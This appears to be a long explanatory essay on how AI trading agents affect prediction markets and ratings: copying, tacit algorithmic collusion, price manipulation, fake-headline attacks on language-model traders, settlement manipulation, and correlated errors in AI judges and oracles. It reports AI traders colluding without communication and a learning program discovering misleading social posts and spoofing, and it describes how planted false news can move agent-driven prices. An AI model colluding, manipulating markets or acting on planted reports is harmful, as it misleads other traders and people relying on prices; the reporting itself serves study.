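The clearest sign of copying in a real prediction market comes from bets on military action. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 longshot bets on Polymarket, defined as bets of at least $2,500 priced at 35 cents or less. It found 556 wallets, which it called orcas, that bet on only one or two kinds of market and won at least 75% of their longshots. Of these, 152 were active in military markets, where together they had won more than $8 million.

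Around major military events, the orcas bet first, and large traders and bots followed. Hours before the US strikes on Iran in June 2025, an orca bet that they would happen. A bot then bet $200,000 on the same outcome and a large trader bet $100,000, according to *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets* (Gillison, 2026).

The order of the bets is consistent with copying, but public news or rumors could have prompted all of them. Some orcas may just have been lucky, since a few of the more than 12,000 wallets betting on longshots would have impressive records by chance. The orcas' average win rate of 97.2% is partly a result of the group selecting them for their success. The bots may not use language models, since the group describes them only as wallets that seem at least partly automated.

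If the bots are copying another trader's bets, they could make the price more accurate, because a real leak would move the price sooner and with more money. But the copies add no information, so a reader who sees three large bets on the same outcome may be seeing what one person knows. If that person is guessing, the bots amplify a guess, and someone who wants to distort the price could place a bet for the bots to copy.

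Copying also changes who profits. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, orcas earned an average return of 132%, while large traders lost 2% and bots lost 1%. In military markets, however, the large traders and bots took most of the total profit because they bet so much more. An insider may learn a secret for free, but someone who has to pay for research may decide it isn't worth doing if copiers will take most of the reward.

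### Why a perfect price would undermine itself

Grossman and Stiglitz turned this concern into a general argument in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980):

1. Some information costs money or effort to gather.
2. Traders will pay for it only if they expect to earn at least as much by trading on it.
3. They can earn money from it only if the price differs from what the information implies.
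4. If the price already reflected everything anyone could learn, there would be no difference to exploit, and people could get the information free by looking at the price.
5. Nobody would then pay for research, so the price would have no costly information to reflect.

A price can't fully reveal information that is expensive to gather. It can settle where its error is just large enough for traders to recover the cost of the research that keeps the error from growing. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) likewise concludes that prices are unpredictable only relative to what a trader knows and what it costs to trade.

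We can use the LMSR to estimate how large the remaining error might be. Near a price of 50 cents with b = 100, a trader can expect to earn about $2 by correcting a 10-cent error, as in the earlier example, but only about $1 by correcting a 7-cent error. If checking the facts costs $1, traders have no reason to do it unless they expect to find the price wrong by 7 cents or more.

On an exchange, the reward for correcting a price comes from people who trade for other reasons, such as insurance or entertainment. Their trades also make it harder to tell which purchases come from informed traders. Under the LMSR, the operator pays the reward and can support more research by choosing a larger b. At b = 1,000, correcting the same 7-cent error earns about $10.

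Ostrovsky proved that rational traders bring the price of a separable contract to its true value. His traders already have their information when the market opens, as Galanis's agents did, so none of them has to decide whether to pay for it. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict this argument.

### When algorithms take the profit from research

Suppose a trader spends $1,000 on research and learns that a 40-cent contract is worth 60 cents. The trader plans to buy 10,000 shares slowly, at an average of 45 cents, and expects to make $1,500, or $500 after paying for the research. But suppose trading algorithms spot the pattern after the trader has bought 2,000 shares at an average of 41 cents, and they push the price to 58. If the trader buys the other 8,000 at that price, the first 2,000 shares earn 19 cents each and the rest earn 2 cents each. That comes to $540, so the trader loses $460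 after paying for the research.

The algorithms made the price more accurate that day. But the trader probably won't pay for research again, and the next contract worth 60 cents may stay at 40.

In *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, Weller (2018) studied 54,879 quarterly observations of US stocks and found evidence that algorithmic trading can keep new information out of prices. A company's earnings report reveals information that investors might have worked out earlier. If they had, much of the price change should come before the announcement. Less of it did when algorithmic trading was more common, and an increase of one standard deviation in algorithmic trading reduced the information in prices before the announcement by 9% to 13%.

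This is strong evidence that prices can respond quickly to available information while investors gather less of it. But it predates language-model agents, which can both react to orders and study a company as an analyst would. The trading algorithms of the time were good at reacting to orders but couldn't do that kind of research.

### Whether cheap AI research solves the problem

If AI agents make research cheaper, smaller pricing errors become worth correcting. In the LMSR example, cutting the cost of checking from $1 to 10 cents lowers the smallest error worth correcting from about 7 cents to just over 2. This threshold falls only about threefold because the profit depends on the square of the error, and it stays above zero as long as research costs anything.

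The long-run findings of Cheng and colleagues on AI-assisted trading and the theoretical work of Galanis and Mikhalishchev on cheaper information also give some reason for optimism. But AI reduces the cost of some kinds of research far more than others. An agent can read a thousand company filings for very little money, but counting the trucks leaving a factory, commissioning a poll or persuading a nurse to describe conditions in a hospital still costs a great deal. Agents that are good at recognizing informed trades could also make this kind of research less profitable than before. Prices might then reflect public documents almost perfectly but less of what nobody has written down. A person who relies on the price could easily miss this change, because the price would still respond within seconds to every announcement.

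Cheap research may also be repetitive. If a thousand agents each pay 10 cents to summarize the same filing with similar models, the market spends $100 on roughly one opinion. Traders also face costs that better research doesn't remove. Noguer i Alonso lists the gap between buying and selling prices, the effect of a trade on the price, and the cost of borrowing money, any of which can stop a trader from using a good forecast. Cheap AI research therefore weakens the argument most when the information is public, and least when it is the scattered local knowledge that Hayek thought prices were good at collecting.

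### Knowing the answer and trading less on it

Informed traders can also earn more by trading less aggressively on what they know. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that simple learning algorithms can discover this strategy without communicating.

A simplified example shows why traders profit from restraint. Two traders know that an asset priced at 50 cents is worth 60. The price rises by 1 cent for every 100 shares either of them buys, and both pay the final price.

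| What the traders do | Lots each buys | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 3.33 | 56.7 cents | $11.11 each |
| Both hold back | 2.5 | 55 cents | $12.50 each |
| One holds back and the other doesn't | 2.5 and 3.75 | 56.25 cents | $9.38 and $14.06 |

Both traders do better if they both hold back, but each can gain $1.56 by competing while the other holds back. The price reader does worst when both traders hold back, because the price then moves only halfway to the true value. Even when they compete, the price falls short of 60 cents.

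In the researchers' simulations, a few informed traders repeatedly trade assets that each last one round. The other participants are noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and investors who respond to the price but not to news. A market maker sets the price, balancing accuracy against the cost of holding unsold assets. Each informed trader uses Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table of estimated earnings for each action in each situation and updates one entry after every round. At first it often picks actions at random to test them, and later it mostly picks the one with the highest estimate.

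Dou and colleagues found two ways these algorithms come to trade less on their information. In the first, a large price move triggers punishment. The algorithms can't see each other's trades, but they can see the last price and the asset's value. They learn to trade cautiously after the price has moved only moderately toward that value, and aggressively after it has moved a lot. In the simplified example, a trader who trades aggressively while the other stays cautious gains $1.56 once. If both then compete, each earns $1.39 less per round than when both were cautious, so two rounds of competition outweigh the gain.

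Each algorithm learns which action has been most profitable after each kind of price, so punishment can arise without any algorithm intending it. The pattern depends on prices that reveal how others traded, so it appears when there is little noise trading and when many investors ignore news. In the example, an algorithm that departs from the pattern raises the price from 55 cents to 56.25. If random trades regularly moved the price by 5 cents, nobody could detect the departure.

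The second mechanism is a bias in learning, and it takes over in noisier markets or when few investors ignore news. Suppose aggressive trading earns $11 on average but anything from a $9 loss to a $31 gain in any one round, while cautious trading reliably earns $10. After a few unlucky rounds, an algorithm's estimate for aggressive trading may fall below $10. It then stops trading aggressively, so it gets no new results to correct the estimate. If lucky rounds push the estimate too high instead, the algorithm keeps trading aggressively, and later results correct it. Estimates that are too low therefore last longer than those that are too high. When every algorithm develops this bias, they all trade cautiously and earn more than they would by competing.

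| | Punishment after price moves | Bias in learning |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Little noise trading and many investors who ignore news | Much noise trading, or few investors who ignore news |
| Effect of less noise trading | More restraint | Less restraint |
| Who mainly loses money to the algorithms | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |

According to Dou and colleagues, both mechanisms make prices less informative, increase mispricing and make it harder to trade without moving the price. A regulator couldn't remove the problem just by making a market quieter or noisier, because a change that weakens one mechanism can encourage the other.

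All the algorithms in the simulations were identical, which helps to produce both kinds of restraint, although the researchers say this isn't strictly necessary. They also suggest that traders would avoid better algorithms for fear of starting a race that wipes out everyone's profits. That seems doubtful, because the first trader to upgrade would profit until the others caught up. The simulations are a proof of concept. They use Q-learning tables, which are far simpler than language-model agents, which start with knowledge of markets and can reason about what their rivals will do.

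### Whether this is collusion

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the Wharton paper's use of the word "collusion". The word means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, but the paper says that its algorithms have no agreement, communication or intent.

Brown's objection to the word "collusion" is reasonable. Antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, and Dou and colleagues themselves say that the behavior falls outside it. They define collusion by its results. Informed traders must earn more than they would by competing, and each must be able to gain for one round, at the others' expense, by trading more aggressively.

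Some restraint is also normal. A single trader with valuable information buys gradually to avoid revealing it, and in the simplified example even competing traders leave the price more than 3 cents too low. The paper's claim is about the additional restraint, which lowers the price from 56.7 cents to 55. Human traders would struggle to sustain it. Yan Ji, one of the researchers, explains in HKUST Business School Magazine that informed investors are always tempted to break an unspoken arrangement for a quick profit, and that they struggle to monitor each other. If algorithms overcome both difficulties by trial and error, they do something human traders rarely manage.

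The objection applies more strongly to the learning bias. An algorithm that has wrongly stopped trading aggressively isn't cooperating with anyone or responding to a threat. "Shared mistake" would be a more accurate description, and the remedy would be better training, not antitrust law.

For someone who relies on the price, the label matters less than the missing information. Regulators have a similar interest. Dou told Fortune (2025) that their main aims include competitive and efficient markets as well as stable ones. In the simulations, researchers can measure how far the price falls short because they know the true value. The problem would be hard to detect in a real market, where a price that moves 5 cents because informed traders held back looks the same as one that moves 5 cents because the news was worth only that much.

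## How prices can be manipulated

Algorithms that don't trade fully on their information can make a price inaccurate without anyone intending it, but some people want prices to be wrong. A campaign may want its candidate to look like a winner, and a shareholder may want the share price to rise for long enough to sell. Manipulators can trade in the market themselves, change what other traders read, or influence the result that determines what each contract pays. AI traders might correct these distortions faster than people do, but one trick might also fool all of them at once.

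### Why a manipulator might make a price more accurate

Hanson, who designed the LMSR, argues that manipulators can make prediction markets more accurate. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) gives the theory behind this argument.

Suppose a contract trades at 50 cents and someone places a large order to buy. Half of such orders come from traders who have learned that the contract is worth 70 cents, and half come from manipulators who have learned nothing, in which case it is still worth 50. Other traders can't tell which kind of buyer this is, so they move the price to 60. That is 10 cents too high if the buyer is a manipulator and 10 cents too low if the buyer is informed. Across many such orders, the errors cancel out.

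*Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, responds to the claim that a big purchase obviously raises the price. Hanson agrees that it does if everyone else's behavior stays the same. But traders who know that manipulators may be present discount every large purchase, so manipulators can't push prices in one direction on average.

Manipulators add noise to prices, but they can also make prices more accurate by making research more profitable. If a trader learned that a contract was worth 70 cents and placed a large order in a market without manipulators, other traders would infer that the buyer knew something, and the price would jump to 70 cents before the buyer could profit much. When the order might have come from a manipulator, the informed buyer can pay about 60 cents. That profit pays for research, so more people do it. In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator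 wants the price to be near a target that other traders don't know. The average target has no effect on the price, and greater uncertainty about the target can make the price more accurate.

The argument assumes that traders are right, on average, about how much manipulation there is. If they believed that 90% of large orders came from informed buyers when only half did, they would move the price to 68 cents, on average 8 cents too high. Some traders must also be able to discover the truth for less than they expect to earn from it, and be willing to bet heavily on what they find. An early draft, Hanson and Oprea's *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), assumes that traders don't mind risk. Finally, the manipulator has to trade in the market, because its losses there pay for other traders' research.

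The assumption that traders judge manipulation correctly is the hardest to defend when most of them run on the same few models. If one copy of a model gives too much weight to large orders, the other copies probably do too, and there may be few skeptical traders to offset them.

Experiments with people have had mixed results. Hanson's post cites two laboratory studies that supported the theory. But *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) found that well-funded manipulators with a single aim could stop a market from pooling traders' information and mislead people who relied on its price. In a theoretical paper, Chen, Gao and colleagues conclude that traders can't trust each other's trades when they are unsure whether someone has a large outside interest in the price. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* describes an experiment in which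 managers who suspected manipulation trusted the market less and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating it.

### Random bets in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi measured how long a trade that contains no information affects a price. From December 2023 to April 2024, they placed bets on Manifold, a site where people traded with a currency they could convert into charitable donations. In each of 817 markets, they either bought "yes" shares until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought "no" shares until it fell by 5 points, or did nothing. They chose at random, so other traders had no good reason to leave the price at its new level.

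Immediately after the bets, prices in the yes and no groups were 10 points apart. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. It was also cheap to create, since the researchers excluded any market in which their bet would have cost more than $2 at the rate for charitable donations.

Some markets resisted better than others. The table shows how much of the gap closed within a week.

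| Feature of the market | Gap closed in markets with the feature | Gap closed in other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous day | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| Above-median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Above-median number of comments | 31% | 16% |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Still, the pattern fits the researchers' model. In its basic version, 11 cautious traders with beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100% undo only about 40% of a push in the price from 50 to 55 cents. Adding traders increases the correction. If traders adopt the market price as their own estimate, they don't correct it at all. A Metaculus forecast may help because it gives traders something besides the market price on which to base their estimates.

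Rasooly and Rozzi later repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. They moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap shrank over the following six days but didn't close.

These results are strong evidence against the simple and common belief that other traders quickly undo any uninformed trade. They don't directly test Hanson and Oprea's theory, in which traders do more research because they expect manipulators. Manifold's traders had little reason to expect strangers making random bets, and the experiment didn't compare the accuracy of markets with and without manipulators. The researchers think a real manipulator who bet repeatedly and varied the amounts could do better than they did.

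Bots looking for mispriced contracts made a large portion of the trades on Manifold, yet the distortions lasted. A bot that follows fixed rules may have no reason to trade when a price moves from 50% to 55% and both are plausible. An AI agent that researched the question before looking at the price could do what Metaculus seems to have done. The agents in Hansen and Lee's herding experiment might do this well, because they mostly ignored others' trades. An agent that treats the price as evidence, and any copies of it, would leave the error in place.

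### How much money a large trader needs

A manipulator with enough money can keep trading against everyone who tries to correct the price. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated an election market with 100 well-informed traders and one "whale", a trader with far more money than the rest. The whale valued the contract at 10 points more than its true value and never revised that valuation. It needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error in the price.

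The researchers also derived a formula for the size of the error. In a simplified version of their model, each trader's order is proportional to their money and to the gap between their valuation and the price. Let s be the whale's share of the money, w its valuation, v the true value and p the price. The price is steady when purchases and sales balance:

(1 − s)(v − p) + s(w − p) = 0

Solving for the price gives p = v + s(w − v), so the price's error is the whale's share of the money multiplied by the whale's own error. A whale with 40% of the money and a valuation 10 points too high raises the price by 4 points. A whale whose valuation was 40 points too high would need only 10% of the money to have the same effect. The 40% figure isn't a general safety threshold, because it depends on how mild the whale's error was in the simulation.

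The distortion lasted longer when other traders were slow to update their beliefs or relied heavily on the market price. Moderate reliance on the price made little difference. When traders relied on it completely, the distortion faded slowly and the price swung back and forth.

Well-informed traders profited when the whale was present, as Hanson and Oprea would expect. But the number of informed traders was fixed, so the simulation can't show whether those profits would attract more of them. It also made prices easier to correct than in many real markets, because every trader received a new, free signal of the true value each round.

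A large trader can move a price without being dishonest. In 2024, a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump to win the US presidential election, which temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket. Trump won, so the trader may have been better informed than other traders, but people watching the price at the time had no easy way to tell whether the higher odds reflected better information.

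### Hostile agents in markets and debates

Begin and colleagues tested markets in which some AI agents deliberately tried to make the market wrong. They told hostile copies of Llama 3.1 8B to identify the right answer to a question and bet against it. They compared these markets with debates, in which each agent answered with reasons, read the others' answers and then answered again. As a baseline, a single honest agent was right about 70% of the time.

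| Hostile agents out of ten | Market was right | Debate was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better when at least half the agents were honest, and the market did better when honest agents were heavily outnumbered. The researchers suggest that when most agents are hostile, misleading arguments spread faster than honest agents can correct them. Agents also lose money when they bet on a wrong answer, but not when they argue for one. They carried their winnings and losses over from one question to the next, so those that were right more often could place larger bets later. Even so, a market that picks the right answer out of two 60% of the time isn't much use to someone relying on the price.

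Begin and colleagues then added a rule that made hostile agents skip a bet when the price of the right answer was above 0.65. With eight hostile agents, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2%, and with nine it rose from 58.4% to 75.2%. The hostile agents skipped about 45% of their trades. The researchers call this self-deterrence, because overturning a strong consensus costs more under the LMSR. With b = 100, it costs about $26 to push the price of the right answer from 0.65 down to 0.50, and about $64 to push it there from 0.95. The hostile agent loses all of this money when the right answer wins.

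This is weak evidence that real attackers would hold back. The experimenters' program made the agents skip the bets. Each agent also started with $100, so it could have afforded the $64. An attacker who cares only about trading profits may well give up, but one who wants news outlets to quote a false price might consider $64 cheap.

The rule also depended on knowing the right answer, which may explain why these markets did better than a single honest agent. When the honest agents were right, the price of the right answer was usually high, and the hostile agents stayed out. When the honest agents shared a misconception, the hostile copies often had it too. They then bet against the wrong answer because they thought it was right, which pushed the price toward the right answer. Begin and colleagues call the improvement an upper bound because their agents were overconfident and placed very large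 bets.

### Changing what the agents read

A manipulator who plants false information can let the agents that believe it do the trading. Those agents then take the losses that the manipulator would take in Hanson and Oprea's theory, so traders who know the truth can still profit by correcting the price. The price will be corrected only if enough traders did not believe the false information.

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, showed how a trading program might come to manipulate prices without anyone intending it. The program learned by trial and error to increase the value of its portfolio. It controlled how many shares it traded and how positive or negative its social media posts were, and a language model wrote the posts. About once a minute, a second trader read a sample of posts from a simulated feed and traded according to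 their general mood. Both traded in a replay of real Nasdaq orders for eight companies' shares and one fund.

The program's average daily profit was 50% higher when it could post as well as trade, at about $803 instead of $533. The second trader's losses grew by 14%. The program had no instruction to mislead anyone, and Byrd notes that it didn't know what its actions meant. It had learned which combinations of trades and posts paid best. Byrd had found earlier that a learning trader could also discover spoofing by accident. Spoofing means placing orders and canceling them before anyone accepts, to create a false impression of supply or demand.

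The 50% figure needs caution because Byrd measured it on the same hour of trading the program was trained on, and the program had earned far less on new data in an earlier test without posts. Results also varied by thousands of dollars between runs, and Byrd reports no significance test for the increase. The second trader lost only about $2 a day more, so most of the program's extra $270 must have come from elsewhere, perhaps the replayed orders, which couldn't react to what was happening. The second trader also followed a simple rule and couldn't learn to rely less on the feed.

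Language-model traders are also vulnerable to false news. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several tests. In one, altering headlines on a single day reduced a trading system's annual return by an average of 3.67 percentage points and by as much as 17.7. In another, 69% of fake news items entered the agent's decision-making, but only 26.7% changed a trade.

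### Fake headlines and simulated crashes

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for language-model trading agents. None both checked the source of a news item and confirmed the news with other sources before acting. None described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Seven of the designs had public code, and none of that code limited losses or positions independently of the model.

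These ratings involve judgment. A language model's separate ratings differed from the researchers' 53% of the time. Academic designs may also lack safeguards that companies add before releasing a product.

The researchers then showed a fake headline to three recent models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google that each held shares in a company. All three sold all their shares. They did the same after reading a fake press release about the technology company Emulex from 2000. That hoax also fooled human investors and cut the company's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

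The danger is that many agents sell at the same time. When Wang and Saxena put 400 agents that behaved like these models into a simulated market, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Each agent sold its whole position in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks didn't start in any of 300 runs with a fake headline. Automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the model did prevent the crashes.

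The agents could also make a fall in prices worse without an attacker. In a simulation of a crash similar in size to the one in US markets in 2010, adding 400 agents that sold when prices fell increased the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%.

The fake-headline result depends on all the agents acting almost at once. Real agents would receive news at different times, and many wouldn't own the stock. The number of agents is plausible, though. By September 2026, Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts that traded through AI agents.

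The formula from Smart and colleagues gives a rough idea of how far a false report could move a prediction market if many agents believed it. Suppose a contract is worth 50 cents, and agents with 40% of the money read a false report and value the contract at 80 cents. The price rises to 62 cents, much as it would if a single trader with that much money had made the same mistake. An attacker could cause this rise without having that money, by planting a report that the agents believe.

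AI agents could also be good at correcting prices after this kind of attack. An agent designed to check reports can look up a company's own announcement within seconds, while a person might take several minutes. But if an agent pauses to confirm every report, its owner may lose profits to faster rivals when the news is true. Mixing models may not help much, as Ross and colleagues' experiment on false commentary suggested.

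### Moving the price that determines the payout

An attacker can also change a contract's result instead of traders' beliefs about it. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied this in a five-minute Polymarket contract on bitcoin. It paid $1 if bitcoin's price was higher at the end than at the start, and nothing otherwise. Someone who held the contract could therefore profit by buying or selling enough bitcoin just before the end to change the result.

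In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract whose result depended on an average of prices from several large exchanges. Researchers looked for unusual trading on Binance, the largest of these exchanges, where prices closely followed the average. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period rose by about 50%. The rise was almost four times as large when the contract was priced near even and a small price move could change the result. In those periods, about a quarter of the late price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas trading based on real news would have had a more lasting effect.

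Dai and colleagues picked out the 10% of periods with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600. When the contract was priced near even and the late trading went against the slightly favored side, the other side won 65% of the time, compared with 41% in normal periods. When one side was priced at 90% or more, it normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when late trading went against it.

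These comparisons somewhat overstate the effect. Large trades move prices for any reason, so surprising results would be more common when such trades occur even without manipulation. The researchers have good arguments against the most obvious innocent explanation, that people who had sold the contract were buying bitcoin to protect themselves. Those traders would have bought gradually, and they would have needed almost no bitcoin once the result seemed certain.

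The study identified 821 wallets as likely manipulators, out of about 243,000 that traded the contract. Over two months, these wallets gained $8.2 million in the suspicious periods and broke even in the rest. In the same suspicious periods, retail traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million. The researchers selected the wallets by their profits and couldn't observe the owners' intentions, so the group may include some lucky traders.

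A change in Polymarket's rules provides stronger evidence. In August 2026, after Bloomberg had reported the first version of the study, Polymarket replaced the price at a single moment with an average. From August 14, the average covered the final 60 seconds, so a push lasting ten seconds had a sixth of its former effect on the result. The unusual late trading largely disappeared. Using the same method, the researchers had identified 921 wallets that made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change. In a similar period afterward, those wallets made $8,000. Luck running out could explain the fall in profits, but not why the late trading on Binance faded at the same time.

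Longer contracts also seem safer. Polymarket's 15-minute bitcoin contract used the same settlement rule as the original five-minute one, but late trading rose by only about 7%, and the researchers found no effect on the price.

This kind of attack can damage two prices. In a model of this attack, traders on the bitcoin exchange know that a late purchase may come from someone trying to change a contract's result, so they learn less from it. The price of bitcoin then reflects less of what informed traders know.

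Better forecasts by AI agents on Polymarket wouldn't stop such attacks. An agent that expected someone to push up bitcoin's price would buy the yes contract, making the contract's price a better forecast of the payout but a worse guide to how bitcoin would have moved without the push. On the bitcoin exchange, fast agents could profit by selling to the manipulator and buying back after the price fell, which would make each push more expensive. But a program that learns only from profit could also discover the attack on its own, as Byrd's program discovered the value of its posts. If many owners used similar programs with similar positions, several programs might push the price in the same direction without any agreement.

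## Ratings and outcomes judged by AI models

The price of a contract on a dated event is eventually checked against the outcome. If AI agents price a bill's passage at 80 cents and the bill fails, the agents that bought lose money and have less to trade with next time. Readers can also use the record of such failures to judge later prices. A hotel's average rating has no such check, so a mistake that most raters share can last indefinitely. A market can also lose this check if AI models decide what happened.

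AI already plays a part in some ratings. Scientists score each other's papers, and conferences use the scores to decide which to accept. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) cites estimates that 15% to 21% of reviews at recent leading venues show signs of help from a language model. Some of these reviewers may have chosen the score themselves and used the model only to polish their writing. Organizers can't easily tell, because tools for detecting machine-written reviews wrongly flag too many reviews.

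### How shared mistakes raise scores

Developers often use one language model to mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues measured how often models give the same wrong answer and tested how these shared errors affect the marks. They took the most accurate model from each company on the 71-model leaderboard and used its answers as the answer key. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high, especially those from the same company, while more accurate models scored too low.

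Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks other models right whenever they agree with it.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers that match the judge's | Wrong answers that match the judge's | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60 | 58 | 11 | 69 |
| Weaker model related to the judge | 60 | 58 | 16 | 74 |
| Stronger model | 90 | 78 | 5 | 83 |
| Perfect model | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

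The perfect model loses 20 points for being right where the judge is wrong. It scores lower than a model that makes some of the judge's mistakes, and a copy of the judge would score 100.

A judge given the correct answers wouldn't make these errors, but ratings of quality have no answer key. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against known answers, separately for each model it grades.

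### Why more raters don't help

Suppose a hotel deserves 3 stars, and AI agents rate it from its description and photos. The agents all use the same model, which overrates hotels with polished descriptions and adds 0.8 stars to every agent's score for this one. Each agent's score also has its own random error of about 1 star.

| Number of AI raters | Expected average | Range that contains 95% of averages |
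|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 3.2 to 4.4 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 3.6 to 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 3.74 to 3.86 |

Suppose a hotel deserves a rating of 3, but 1,000 AI agents running on the same model share a bias that adds 0.8. Adding more of these agents averages out random error but not the shared bias, so the wrong rating only looks more certain. If people without this bias replaced 200 of the agents, the average would still be 3.64. Travelers could still compare hotels if the model overrated all of them equally, but it gives higher ratings to hotels with the best-written descriptions, and owners can learn what raises its ratings.

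*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that harmless filler text could sway AI judges. Its measure of this bias was 0.547 for a small Qwen model and about 0.13 for a stronger MiniMax model. Having a model vote several times helped little, because its errors were strongly correlated between votes (at least 0.94 for Qwen and about 0.7 for MiniMax).

Panels of different models do somewhat better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine judges from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and the last four added only 0.22 of that.

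All nine judges on the panel gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 29 of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Some of the items were ambiguous, though, so a judge that disagreed with most people wasn't always mistaken.

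### When AI models settle a market

Kalshi's staff decide how its contracts pay out. Polymarket uses a system run by UMA, a blockchain project, in which someone proposes a result and backs it with a deposit. The result stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period, usually two hours to two days. Holders of UMA's tokens vote on disputes, which arise in about 1.5% of cases.

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether three language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, could resolve prediction market questions. The test used 1,189 Kalshi questions that had closed since May 2025 and treated Kalshi's own decisions as the correct answers. For each question, all three models read the same sources, up to ten, from a search engine.

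| Design | How it works | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | DeepSeek-V3 decides alone | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | The three models answer separately | 82.9% |
| Weighted vote | As above, but confident answers count for more | 83.4% |
| Debate | Each model reads the others' reasoning and may change its answer before the vote | 76.1% |

A majority vote of the three models would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent. But the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, making the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. All three models agreed on the wrong answer in 114 of the majority vote's 203 errors.

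One of these questions was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes. The correct answer was yes. All three models identified cuts in the sources totaling about $825 billion, but they answered no because no source confirmed that a bill had become law. Another question was whether the S&P 500 share index had risen above a certain level. The search had found only old forecasts, and the models treated the lack of later reports as evidence that the index hadn't reached that level.

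The debate design made about 80 more errors than the majority vote. Kota blames confident models that talked others out of correct answers, but the counts don't support this. During the debate, models changed 45 answers from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two. Some other difference between the two runs probably explains most of the gap. Even when all three models agreed before any debate, they were right only 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the voting design, although the procedure up to that point was meant to be identical.

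Kota proposes settling a question automatically only if all three models agree and are highly confident, and leaving the rest to people. This rule would have settled 47% of the questions with 97.9% accuracy, but it would have let through 12 wrong decisions with no disagreement or low confidence to alert anyone. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but the rule can't catch a mistake that all three make with high confidence.

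### When traders and judges share a model

Suppose AI agents running on the same models as the judges trade the Medicaid contract after the bill has become law. They make the same mistake as the judges and price a yes share at 10 cents. Someone who has read the law knows the answer is yes. With a reliable judge, each share this person bought at 10 cents would earn 90 cents, and the purchases would push the price toward the truth.

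If there is a 95% chance that the AI judges will wrongly decide on no, a yes share is worth only 5 cents, so the informed person does better by selling at 10 cents. More generally, if the chance that the judges share the agents' mistake is s, a yes share is worth 1 − s dollars, and buying it is profitable only below that price. When the judges do share the mistake, the agents collect money they should have lost and have more to trade with in the next market.

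The market's record can't reveal the AI judges' errors. For example, 100 contracts that each pay $1 if an event happens might be priced at 10 cents. If 40 of the events happen but the AI judges recognize only 10 of them, the official results will show perfect calibration, because 10% of the contracts paid out.

According to Kota, UMA's AI settlement tool checks its answers against live prices on Polymarket. This should catch an isolated mistake by the tool, but it can't catch an error that traders share. If traders expect the tool to answer no, their low price will seem to confirm that answer. There is still an outside check as long as a losing trader can challenge the result and people vote on it without just asking the same model.

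### Paying for honest answers without an outcome

Peer prediction, which pays each rater for how well their answer predicts someone else's, is the main proposal for rewarding honesty when nobody can check the truth. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A separate model estimates the probability of rater B's answer, first without seeing rater A's answer and then after seeing it. Rater A receives

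payment = log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

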